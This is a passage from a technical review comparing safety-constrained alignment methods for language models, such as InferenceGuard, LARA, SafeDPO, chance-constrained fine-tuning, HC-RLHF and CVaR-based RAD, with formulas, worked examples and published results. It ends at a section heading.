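Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. They also ran a standard beam search, which keeps the most promising partial responses at each stage, with two scoring rules. One subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The other uses the safety budget. All the searches in the table use 128 candidates, and InferenceGuard includes the critic.

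| Model | Method | Reward | Average cost | Within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No search | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| | Beam search, multiplier | 6.58 | −1.02 | 50.2% | 32 |
| | Beam search, budget | 8.29 | 0.64 | 58.9% | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | No search | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| | Beam search, multiplier | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4% | 64 |
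| | Beam search, budget | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4% | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

The two beam searches show that a lower average cost can come with more unsafe responses. On both models, the search with the multiplier had a lower average cost than the search with the budget, but more of its responses broke the budget and its reward was lower. Ji and colleagues say that the multiplier makes answers that are already safe too cautious. This comparison is cleaner than the one between RePO and Safe RLHF because both searches use the same language model and number of candidates, and neither involves training.

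Ji and colleagues didn't tune the multiplier to a limit, but a larger one might not have helped much. In a simpler search that picked the best of 500 complete responses from Alpaca-7B, raising the multiplier from 5 to 10 increased the share of selected responses within the budget only from 52.2% to 54.0%.

These shares aren't comparable with the safe rates of SafeDPO or RePO, because they count responses with a cumulative cost of up to 10, while a safe response is usually defined as one with a cost of zero or less. The average cost also seems to be on a different scale from the cumulative cost, since about 70% of Alpaca's unaided responses had a cumulative cost above 10 but their average cost was 1.33.

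The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so 100% means that every response was within the budget according to that model. A response can stay within the budget and still be useless. When the cost model guided ARGS, a token-by-token method, 98.4% of Beaver's responses stayed within the budget, but their average reward was 0.01 and the published examples are barely coherent.

Searching for the highest reward can also magnify the cost model's mistakes. Suppose 115 of 128 candidates are harmful and the other 13 are refusals. If the cost model misses 4% of harmful responses and accepts all refusals, a random choice among the candidates that pass would be harmful about 26% of the time. But if the harmful responses have higher rewards than the refusals, the search will choose a harmful one whenever any pass, which happens about 99% of the time if errors are independent. Real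 errors are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but a search over many candidates still needs a much more accurate cost model than a single check does.

### One multiplier for every prompt

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, also leaves the language model unchanged, but it enforces an expected-cost constraint. Developers sample several responses to each of a small set of calibration prompts, then search for the λ at which the ideal model's average cost would equal the limit. The search is quick because the average cost never rises as λ increases. Afterwards, the model generates N responses to each new prompt, and the program picks the one with the highest R − λC, a procedure called Best-of-N.

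Since λ is fitted to an average, safety compensation is still possible. LARA can also choose an unsafe response when a safe one is available. With the λ of 0.6 fitted for Llama 3.2 3B, an unsafe response with reward 4 and cost +0.5 scores 3.7, while a refusal with reward 0 and cost −5 scores 3.0. LARA would pick the unsafe response, whereas a rule that first discards every response with a positive cost would pick the refusal.

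The method worked as designed in tests on Llama and Qwen models. The average cost exceeded the limit when λ was below the fitted value, and raising λ above that value met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. On Llama, separate reward and cost models rated Best-of-N with the fitted λ as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as safe. These comparisons use average scores, so they don't show how many prompts still received unsafe responses.

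Changing λ had almost no effect on the ratings from a second judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Kim and colleagues noticed a similar pattern with GPT-4, which often rated informative but harmful answers as unhelpful. Such judges may therefore understate how much a safety method reduces helpfulness.

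The paper also proves that the fitted λ approaches the best value as the calibration set grows, but the bound is far too loose to use. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and λ is capped at 2, getting one error term below 0.1 requires about 700 billion sampled responses per prompt. The theorem also assumes that calibration prompts come from the same distribution as later ones. The paper describes the method as exact for Best-of-N, although picking the best of N responses only approximates the ideal model. For methods that choose one token at a time, it presents λ as a heuristic.

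### Guarantees and computing costs

| | SafeDPO | InferenceGuard | LARA with Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for the ideal solution | No unsafe responses | Every response stays within its budget | The average cost meets the limit |
| Main assumptions | Every prompt has safe responses with total probability of at least δ; the loss covers all possible pairs | Some policy always stays within the budget; costs are never negative | Some model has an average cost below the limit; calibration prompts are representative |
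| What decides whether a response is unsafe | Annotators' labels | The cost model | The cost model |
| Computing cost | 23 minutes of training, with no extra work per response | 39 to 71 seconds per response, instead of about 1 | A short calibration, then N responses per prompt |

SafeDPO needs much less compute than InferenceGuard when a model has many users. Training with SafeDPO took as long as InferenceGuard would take to produce 20 to 36 responses, although SafeDPO ran on newer hardware. But checking during generation lets developers change the cost model or the budget without retraining the language model.

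Developers can also combine training with checks during generation. With the same number of candidates, InferenceGuard kept 91% of Alpaca's responses within the budget, at 71 seconds per response, and 100% of Beaver's, at 39 seconds. Beaver's earlier safety training had made safe responses more common, so they were easier to find.

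## Can a limit on the share of failures replace a limit on the average?

A chance constraint limits the share of responses that fail, for example to 1%. Every failure counts equally, however severe, so very low costs can't offset high ones. But if the share is measured across all prompts together, adding many easy prompts still lowers it without making any response safer.

The idea comes from industrial planning. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) studied how to schedule heating oil production when weather and demand are uncertain. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) turned the approach into a general method. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) described it as permitting violations "up to specified probability limits".

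Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe a limit on the share of failures, called a chance constraint, as a compromise, because meeting a requirement in every possible case may be impractical or even impossible. They identify two difficulties with these constraints. Checking one often requires random sampling, and a small allowed share of failures requires a great many samples. The solutions that meet the limit may also form an irregular set, which makes the best one hard to find.

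### Limiting how many safe answers become less likely

Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint when a developer fine-tunes an existing model for a new task. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training, especially if some of the examples are harmful. The developer therefore also keeps a safety dataset, in which each prompt xᵢ has an approved safe answer yᵢ. The degradation on example i is:

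Δᵢ = log π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π is the current model. If Δᵢ is positive, the approved answer has become less likely. The constraint allows degradation above a threshold τ on at most a share α of the examples.

In their main experiments, α is 5% and τ is 0.1. Their definition uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, so a degradation of 0.1 means that the answer's probability has fallen by about 10%. For a 100-token answer, that is an average fall of only 0.1% per token.

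### From a step to a slope

To count failures, the constraint uses an indicator that is 1 if Δᵢ exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Gradient-based training depends on how a small change in the model changes this count. Such a change almost never moves an example across the threshold, so the derivative is almost always zero and doesn't show how to reduce failures.

Entesari and Fazlyab replace the indicator with a majoriser, a function φ that is never below it. They then require:

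mean of φ(Δᵢ − τ) ≤ α

Since φ is at least 1 for every failure, any model that meets this limit also meets the original one. The new limit is stricter because φ is also positive for examples just below the threshold and greater than 1 for severe failures.

One possible choice is the exponential, φ(z) = e^(βz), where β sets the steepness. Taking logarithms turns the limit into:

(1/β) · log(mean of e^(βΔᵢ)) ≤ τ − (1/β) · log(1/α)

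The left side is the entropic risk of the degradation, which is close to the mean when β is small and to the worst case when β is large. Suppose 10 of 100 examples degrade by 0.5 and the other 90 improve by 0.1. The mean is −0.04, but with β = 30 the entropic risk is 0.42. A small β makes the limit very demanding. With α = 5% and τ = 0.1, an unchanged model passes only if β is at least 30.

For their experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab chose the ramp, φ(z) = max(1 + βz, 0), with β = 10. With τ = 0.1, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δᵢ, 0), and the constraint becomes:

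mean of max(Δᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005

This is still a limit on an average, but the average is rectified, as in RePO, so examples that improve can't offset those that degrade. By Markov's inequality, it also limits the share of failures, since at most 0.005/0.1 = 5% of examples can degrade by 0.1 or more.

The step causes this difficulty only because the safety examples are fixed texts. If a model generates its own responses, the gradient of its probability of an unsafe response is the average of 1{unsafe} · ∇log π(y | x). The indicator only multiplies the gradient of log π, so training never has to differentiate the indicator itself. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this formula for robots. The main obstacle there is sampling, because each update would need at least 120,000 trial runs for the paper's safety theorem to keep the estimated failure probability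 within one percentage point with 99% confidence.

### The ramp and the worst cases

The ramp is the tightest majoriser in a broad class. Nemirovski and Shapiro consider convex functions that never decrease, are never negative and equal 1 at zero. Such a function never falls below its tangent at zero, which has the form 1 + βz. Since it is also never negative, it is never below the ramp with the same slope, max(0, 1 + βz).

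The ramp also connects the chance constraint to CVaR, the average within the worst stated fraction of cases. Let c = τ − 1/β, the point where the ramp starts to rise. Multiplying the ramp constraint by 1/(αβ) and rearranging gives:

c + (1/α) · mean of max(Δᵢ − c, 0) ≤ τ

The left side is smallest when c is the 95th percentile of the degradation. Its value is then the CVaR, which is the average degradation over the worst 5% of examples. So some β satisfies the ramp constraint, at least in the limit of very large β, exactly when this average is at most 0.1.

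With β fixed at 10, c stays at zero and the constraint is stricter than the CVaR limit. The table compares the limits on four invented sets of 100 examples.

| Degradation of the 100 examples | Mean | Share above 0.1 (limit 5%) | Mean of worst 5% (limit 0.1) | Mean of ramp, β = 10 (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 degrade by 0.12, the rest don't change | 0.005 | 4%, passes | 0.096, passes | 0.048, passes |
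| All degrade by 0.05 | 0.05 | 0%, passes | 0.05, passes | 0.5, fails |
| 1 degrades by 2, the rest don't change | 0.02 | 1%, passes | 0.4, fails | 0.2, fails |
| 10 degrade by 0.5, the rest improve by 0.1 | −0.04 | 10%, fails | 0.5, fails | 0.5, fails |

The last set would meet an average limit of zero. The third set shows that the ramp also limits how severe a failure can be, which a pure chance constraint doesn't. This protection weakens as the dataset grows. With 5,000 safety examples, the ramp constraint would still allow one example to degrade by 25 if no others degraded, making its approved answer about 70 billion times less likely.

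### Correcting each training step

Let g be the mean of the ramp minus α, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0, and let L be the loss on the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model's parameters in the direction −∇L. Entesari and Fazlyab choose the direction d closest to this one that satisfies:

∇g · d ≤ −κg

The left side is the rate at which g changes. If the model is within the limit, g may rise, but more slowly the closer it is to zero. If the model is over the limit, g must fall. When ordinary fine-tuning already satisfies the condition, it goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the solution is:

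d = −∇L − λ∇g, where λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L)/‖∇g‖²

For example, suppose the model is exactly at the limit, with −∇L = (3, 1) and ∇g = (2, 0). Then λ = 1.5 and d = (0, 1). The correction removes the part of the step that would raise g and keeps the rest.

This λ is recalculated from scratch at each step, so unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, it doesn't have to build up over many steps before it takes effect. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one divided by the learning rate. To a first approximation, a step can then reach the limit but not exceed it.

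The guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, but training estimates both from 10 safety examples per step. A single example that degrades by more than 0.05 puts a batch over the limit. If 5% of all examples degraded that much, about 40% of batches would contain at least one of them, and the other 60% might trigger no correction. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety buffer to g to allow for this noise.

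The ramp also has the same slope wherever it rises, so an example that has degraded by 0.01 gets the same weight in the correction as one that has degraded by 5. The exponential would put much more weight on the worst examples.

### Results with half the training data harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3.5-4B, on 5,000 prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. Each resulting "aligned" model served as the reference π₀. They then fine-tuned each one on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful BeaverTails answers and half from an ordinary task. The tasks were SST-2 (judging whether a text is positive or negative), AG News (sorting news by topic) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

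To measure harm, they generated responses to 700 other harmful prompts and counted the responses that a classifier gave a harm probability above 0.4. The table shows the percentage of responses above this threshold, with task accuracy in brackets. Two of the rival defences are SafeLoRA, which edits the model after fine-tuning to bring it closer to the aligned one, and AsFT, which penalises changes that point away from the direction of the earlier safety training.

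| Model and task | Aligned model | No defence | Chance constraint | SafeLoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0 (94.0) | 54.6 (97.3) | 34.0 (95.7) | 36.3 (95.2) | 37.1 (95.2) |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0 (17.0) | 63.7 (63.3) | 36.0 (26.7) | 35.8 (13.5) | 34.8 (13.8) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6 (98.0) | 67.0 (98.0) | 53.9 (95.7) | 53.1 (96.7) | 52.9 (97.2) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6 (25.0) | 68.1 (30.0) | 54.8 (32.5) | 50.1 (25.8) | 52.9 (23.5) |
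| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6 (83.0) | 91.0 (99.5) | 77.6 (98.5) | 79.4 (87.8) | 80.0 (98.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6 (17.5) | 89.4 (35.5) | 79.4 (26.8) | 77.8 (17.3) | 79.6 (20.5) |

The method kept harm close to the level of the aligned model in every case. Harm also increased little as the attack grew stronger. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, raising the harmful share of the training data from 5% to 50% increased the harmful share of responses from 31% to 34%, compared with an increase from 43% to 55% without a defence.

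SafeLoRA and AsFT sometimes led to less harm than Entesari and Fazlyab's method, including on both Qwen-3.5-9B tasks in the table. Entesari and Fazlyab respond that it is fairer to compare how much each method learns while keeping harm at the aligned level. Their method does best by this standard on GSM8K. With Qwen-3.5-4B, however, its accuracy there varied widely between runs and was far below the 63% reached without a defence. It also roughly doubles the time per training step.

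The paper's main argument is that limiting the share of failures works better than limiting the average degradation. Its Proposition 2.1 supports this only in theory. The results show that the method as a whole works well, but they don't show that this kind of limit is better, because none of the rival methods applies the same gradient correction to a limit on the average.

### Why a 5% limit can coexist with 78% harm

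The constraint limits how much worse the model gets than the reference model, which was already harmful. On Llama, the original model gave harmful responses to 55% of the test prompts, and the alignment stage raised this to 79%. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the share rose from 43% to 55%. A method that keeps the model close to such a reference can't be expected to make it safe.

The approved answers are also only a tiny part of what the model can say. Suppose the reference model gives the approved answer to a prompt 0.001% of the time, other safe answers 70% of the time and harmful answers the rest of the time. If the approved answer stayed at 0.001% after fine-tuning, the degradation on this example would be zero, even though fine-tuning could have cut the other safe answers to 10% and raised the harmful ones to 90%.

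Another experiment suggests that this gap matters in practice. Entesari and Fazlyab also started from models aligned with Antibody, a different defence. These models had much lower rates of harm, but when they were fine-tuned on SST-2 under the constraint, with the same settings, the harmful share still rose from 20% to 38% on Qwen-3.5-4B, from 22% to 44% on Qwen-3.5-9B and from 43% to 64% on Llama. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the likelihood of the approved answers doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and add that a safer reference may need a smaller τ.

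They don't report how many safety examples exceeded the threshold, so part of the rise could also come from failures to meet the constraint. But changing the constraint had surprisingly little effect on harm. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, the harmful share stayed between 30% and 32% as α varied from 1% to 20%. Reducing β from 10 to 1 lowered the harmful share only from 32% to 30%, even though the constraint at β = 1 requires approved answers to become more likely, with an average Δ of at most −0.85.

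Entesari and Fazlyab suggest applying the chance constraint to the model's own responses instead, with a reward model as the judge. This would bring the method closer to the overall chance constraint on unsafe responses, E[p(x)] ≤ α.

### Confidence that the average meets the limit

A method can also use probability without limiting the share of failures at all. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the expected-cost constraint of Safe RLHF but ask how sure a developer can be that the trained model meets it. Their method, HC-RLHF, guarantees:

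P(average cost of the returned model ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.1, if the method were repeated with fresh data each time, at most 10% of runs would return a model that breaks the limit b. The 10% doesn't limit how many of a model's responses are unsafe.

HC-RLHF has three steps:

1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, mean cost + K · standard deviation ≤ b.
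3. It generates responses to the test prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may keep the old model.

The bound in step 3 comes from Student's t-test:

mean cost + t · (standard deviation)/√m

Here m is the number of test responses, and t is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. If the costs have a standard deviation of 8 and m is 4,000, as in the experiments, the margin is 0.16. The pessimism in step 2 is much greater, because a model that has trained repeatedly on the same prompts may look safer on them than it is. With the published settings and 128 responses per step, K is about 0.5, so for the same standard deviation the training target is an average about 4 points below the limit.

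The theorem assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 responses, and that users send the same kinds of prompts that are in the test set. It also covers only a single test, so if a developer retrained after each rejection and tested again, the risk of eventually accepting a bad model could be higher than 10%.

The cost model is a less obvious weakness. Chittepu and colleagues fit it to comparisons alone, whereas Safe RLHF also uses safe/unsafe labels to set the zero point of its cost. Their guarantee therefore applies to a score whose zero doesn't mark the border between safe and unsafe.

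### Why compensation is still possible

HC-RLHF's guarantee is still about expected cost, although *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* describes the method as replacing the expectation constraint with a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose half of the 4,000 test responses have a cost of −10 and the other half +5. The average is −2.5 and the upper confidence bound on the average is about −2.35, so the model passes if the limit is zero. More test data would only make the developer more certain that the average is −2.5.

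The pessimistic training constraint reduces compensation, because very uneven costs have a large standard deviation. With K = 0.5, the same mixture gives −2.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 1.25, which is over the limit. But if the safe half had a cost of −20 instead of −10, the result would be −1.25, which satisfies the constraint. Peng and colleagues' objection to expected-cost constraints therefore applies to HC-RLHF too.

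In the experiments, the cost model rated at least 97% of responses from each of the three trained models as safe. On 100 test prompts with Llama 3.2-3B, GPT-4o-mini judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless than Safe RLHF's 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time. It judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. Since HC-RLHF trains towards a lower average cost, a Safe RLHF run with a stricter limit would have been a fairer comparison on harmlessness.

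Chittepu and colleagues also tested the guarantee directly by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B. The returned model never exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every model also passed the test in step 3, so these runs don't show whether the test would reject a model that exceeds the limit.

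Another experiment tested five limits between 0 and −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

A developer could use the same kind of test to limit the share of failures by giving each unsafe response a cost of 1 and each safe one a cost of 0. With 4,000 test responses, a model would pass a 1% limit if at most about 0.8% were unsafe. The failures could still be concentrated on a few prompts, as with any pooled limit.

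### A chance constraint for each prompt

Entesari and Fazlyab's method and HC-RLHF both pool cases across prompts. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) instead sets a limit for each prompt separately.

| Method | What it limits | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Share of approved answers that become much less likely | All safety examples together |
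| HC-RLHF | Average cost, with high confidence | All prompts and responses together |
| Mohandas | Probability of an invalid response | Each prompt separately |

Mohandas studies hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, though the same procedure could work for harmful responses. The language model answers a prompt repeatedly, and a checker marks each answer as valid or invalid. After n answers, the procedure calculates the share of invalid ones and a margin of error:

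rₙ = √(log(2 · log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n))

If the share of failures plus the margin is within the limit, the model generates one more answer and the system returns it. If the share minus the margin is above the limit, or if the answers run out before either condition holds, the system returns nothing. The margin accounts for checking after every answer, so stopping early doesn't invalidate the result.

The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B with a loose limit of 40% invalid answers, δ = 0.05 and at most 40 answers per question. The procedure accepted all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, many of which had no knowable answer. Mohandas reports that easy questions needed 9.3 answers on average. But the published formula requires 17 even for a question with no invalid answers, so the experiment must have used a smaller margin than the theorem's.

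A strict limit would require many more answers. To certify a 1% limit with this formula, the model would have to answer a single prompt about 32,000 times without a failure. If the developer fixed the number of answers in advance and checked only once, 299 answers without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence. That is still too many to generate for every user's question, but it could be practical for a short list of especially dangerous prompts.

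## Can training target the worst part of the cost distribution?

A chance constraint limits how often failures occur, but not how bad they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also accounts for severity, because it is the average cost of a set share of cases, such as the worst 10%. Several methods train language models to lower CVaR or a similar measure. Some rank the responses to all prompts together to find the worst, while others look for the worst responses to each prompt.

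### Quantiles, tail averages and weights

The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a share q of cases doesn't exceed. Q(0.5) is the median, and the worst 10% of cases begin at Q(0.9). Averaging Q(q) over q from 0 to 1 gives the mean cost, and averaging it from 0.9 to 1 gives the CVaR of the worst 10%.

Both are examples of a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of quantiles:

ρ(C) = ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

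The weight w(q) is never negative, averages one, and never falls as q rises, so worse cases count at least as much as better ones.

Suppose a steady model has costs of −5 and −1 equally often, while a volatile model has a cost of −5 in 90% of cases and +15 in the other 10%. Both have a mean of −3, so both would meet the limit that Dai and colleagues used in the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

| Measure | Weight w(q) | Steady model | Volatile model |
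|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 2 above q = 0.5, otherwise 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear | 2q | −2 | −1.2 |
| Power | 3q² | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 above q = 0.9, otherwise 0 | −1 | +15 |

The comparison depends heavily on the fraction chosen. Within the worst half of responses, the volatile model still has enough safe ones to offset its severe failures, so it looks no riskier than the steady model.

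A CVaR limit of zero on the worst 10% of responses also limits the mean cost to zero, because the average of the worst cases can't be lower than the average of all cases. It also implies that at most 10% of responses are unsafe. But safe responses can still offset unsafe ones within the worst 10%. If half of them have a cost of +5 and the other half −5, the CVaR is zero and 5% of all responses are unsafe. As the fraction of responses included in the CVaR shrinks towards zero, the limit approaches the per-response constraint.

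RePO's rectified cost also controls CVaR. The CVaR formula behind the ramp constraint gives an upper bound for any threshold c. For the worst fraction α, setting c to zero gives:

CVaR ≤ E[max(C, 0)]/α

If the mean rectified cost is 0.01, for example, the worst 1% of responses have an average cost of at most 1.

### Comparing the whole distribution with the reference model's

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the trained model's cost distribution with the reference model's. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the trained model's cost is no higher at any quantile, so it is no more likely to exceed any given threshold. Every spectral risk measure of its cost is then also no higher than the reference model's.

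Dominance only guarantees safety relative to the reference model. In the experiments, the reference model responded safely 55% of the time, so dominance alone would let the trained model be unsafe up to 45% of the time. RAD therefore asks for an improvement of a certain size. Writing Q₀ for the reference model's quantiles and Q for the trained model's, we can separate the quantiles that improve from those that get worse:

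gain = ∫ w(q) · max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) dq
loss = ∫ w(q) · max(Q(q) − Q₀(q), 0) dq

RAD maximises reward minus the KL penalty, subject to gain ≥ κ. The weights decide which quantiles matter. Uniform weights correspond to the mean, and weights that are zero below q = 0.9 correspond to the CVaR of the worst 10%. The resulting risk is:

trained model's risk = reference model's risk − gain + loss

A gain of κ therefore guarantees that the risk falls by κ only if the loss is zero, meaning that no quantile with a positive weight gets worse, but the constraint does not limit the loss.

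Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of −10 and the other half +10. After training, the lower half falls to −35, the next 40% stays at +10, and the worst 10% rises to +60. With uniform weights, the gain is 12.5, which satisfies RAD's constraint at κ = 10 even though the cost of the worst 10% is six times what it was. The mean cost is −7.5, so the model would violate a limit of −10 on average cost.

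With uniform weights and a reference mean of zero, every model that meets an average limit of −10 also meets RAD's constraint at κ = 10, but the reverse isn't true, so RAD's constraint is looser than the average limit it replaces. With CVaR weights, the constraint would rule out the model in the example, because its worst 10% didn't improve. It would still allow the worst 1% to get worse if the rest of the tail improved enough.

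Requiring a loss of zero would enforce dominance itself. If we also replaced the reference model's costs with a constant zero, the loss under uniform weights would equal E[max(C, 0)], and the requirement would become RePO's constraint. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* states that the loss typically approaches zero as training converges, but its results include only the difference between gain and loss.

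### How RAD turns quantiles into a training signal

Each update has four steps:

1. RAD collects the costs of sampled responses and calculates their quantiles for the trained and reference models.
2. It computes the gain as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another.
3. It calculates how much the gain would rise if each of the trained model's quantiles fell slightly.
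4. It gives each response a bonus for every quantile at or above the response's cost, and adds the bonus, multiplied by λ, to the reward.

In step 2, matching a trained-model cost x with a reference cost y carries a penalty of max(y − x, 0). The plan with the smallest total penalty matches the lowest trained-model cost with the lowest reference cost, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, and its total penalty equals the gain. Sorting would be enough to calculate this total, but the best plan can change abruptly when two costs swap places. RAD therefore adds a small entropy term, which spreads the matches slightly and makes the result change smoothly. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the smoothed plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table.

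The bonus in step 4 differs from the cost term in Safe RLHF. An exact gradient would divide each quantile's contribution by the density of costs there, but RAD omits this factor because the density is unknown. As a result, if the weights are uniform and every quantile has improved, the bonus is the share of quantiles at or above the response's cost. A response with the median cost gets 0.5, and the safest response gets 1, whether its cost is −20 or −200. Very low costs therefore add only limited credit during training, although they can still count in full towards the gain.

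With CVaR weights, all responses outside the worst 10% get the same bonus, so, as with RePO, training does not directly reward making an already safe response safer. RePO's threshold is always zero, while RAD's moves with the 90th percentile of the model's costs.

The signal is weakest at quantiles where the trained model has become worse than the reference model. Without smoothing, slightly reducing such a quantile doesn't change the gain. If costs of +15 and +60 both lie above every improved quantile, they get the same bonus of zero, so training doesn't distinguish between them.

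### RAD's results

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and compared seven weightings with Safe RLHF. RAD had κ = 10 and Safe RLHF had an average limit of −10, which would correspond to the same reduction in mean cost if no quantile got worse. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard deviations for the safe rates and cost measures. A positive reduction means that RAD had a lower cost or risk than Safe RLHF. The last two columns report GPT-4o-mini's judgments of which response was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The remaining comparisons were ties.

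| Weighting | Safe rate | Reduction in mean cost | Reduction in weighted risk | HarmBench: RAD wins | HarmBench: RAD loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Single quantile (VaR) | 88% ± 10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% ± 0 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
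| Wang | 96% ± 0 | 5.7 ± 5.0 | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF had a safe rate of 93%. The paper didn't normalise the weights, so the weighted cost reductions are on an arbitrary scale and their sizes can't be compared between rows.

The CVaR row is the clearest evidence that targeting the tail changes what a model learns. That model had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF, but much lower costs in the tail and a higher safe rate. Uniform weighting serves as a control because it uses the same algorithm without emphasising the tail. It did about as well as Safe RLHF, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the weights rather than the new algorithm. However, the uniform result is uncertain because it comes from only three runs, with a standard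 deviation of five points.

VaR, or value at risk, is the cost at a single quantile, here the 90th percentile. It isn't a spectral risk measure, because it doesn't account for costs above that percentile. RAD spreads the weight over nearby quantiles to make training possible, but the VaR models still varied most between runs and had the lowest average safe rate.

Greater safety sometimes made the model less helpful. According to the reward model, the VaR, CVaR and linear versions gave the more helpful response less often than Safe RLHF did. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

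On HarmBench, the uniform weighting did no better than Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* attributes the better results of other weightings to their greater emphasis on the tail, but the Wang weighting also emphasises the tail and did no better than Safe RLHF either. The CVaR weighting led by only 3.7 percentage points, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points across runs. The power weighting's lead is the most convincing, at about 10 points with standard deviations below 3.

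The cost model also adds uncertainty. Like HC-RLHF's, it is learned only from comparisons, so its zero point is unreliable. Adding the same constant to every cost wouldn't affect the comparison of quantiles. But comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, and these constants affect which responses fall in the tail.

### One tail for all prompts or one for each

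RAD ranks costs from all prompts together, so a limit on this pooled tail restricts the worst cases overall but guarantees little about any particular prompt. For example, the first round of Safe RLHF had 5,318 prompts. If they are equally likely, the worst 1% of responses can include every response to 53 prompts. Even with a CVaR limit of zero on that 1%, about 26 prompts could always receive responses with a cost of +5 if the rest of the tail had a cost of −5.

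A within-prompt tail contains the worst responses to a single prompt. If the CVaR of the worst 1% is at most zero on every prompt, then no prompt has more than a 1% chance of an unsafe response. The CVaR condition thus enforces the per-prompt chance constraint and also gives some control over severity.

The limit must apply to each prompt separately, because averaging the within-prompt tails over prompts again lets low costs on some prompts offset high costs on others. The table compares the possible constraints for the uneven and erratic models from earlier, and for a third model that always has a cost of +5 on one prompt in 100 and −10 on the others. The tail is the worst half of responses.

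| Measure | Uneven model | Erratic model | One bad prompt in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −2.5 | −2.5 | −9.85 |
| Pooled tail | +5 | +5 | −9.7 |
| Within-prompt tail, averaged over prompts | −2.5 | +5 | −9.85 |
| Within-prompt tail on the worst prompt | +5 | +5 | +5 |

With a limit of zero, only the last measure rejects all three models. Averaging the within-prompt tails rejects the erratic model, because its tail is bad on every prompt, but not the uneven model, whose tail is bad on only one.

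The tail of the cost distribution is harder to estimate for a single prompt than for a batch pooled across prompts. A batch of 128 responses has about 13 in its worst 10%. To get 13 such responses for one prompt, the model would have to answer that prompt about 130 times.

### Training on the worst responses in a batch

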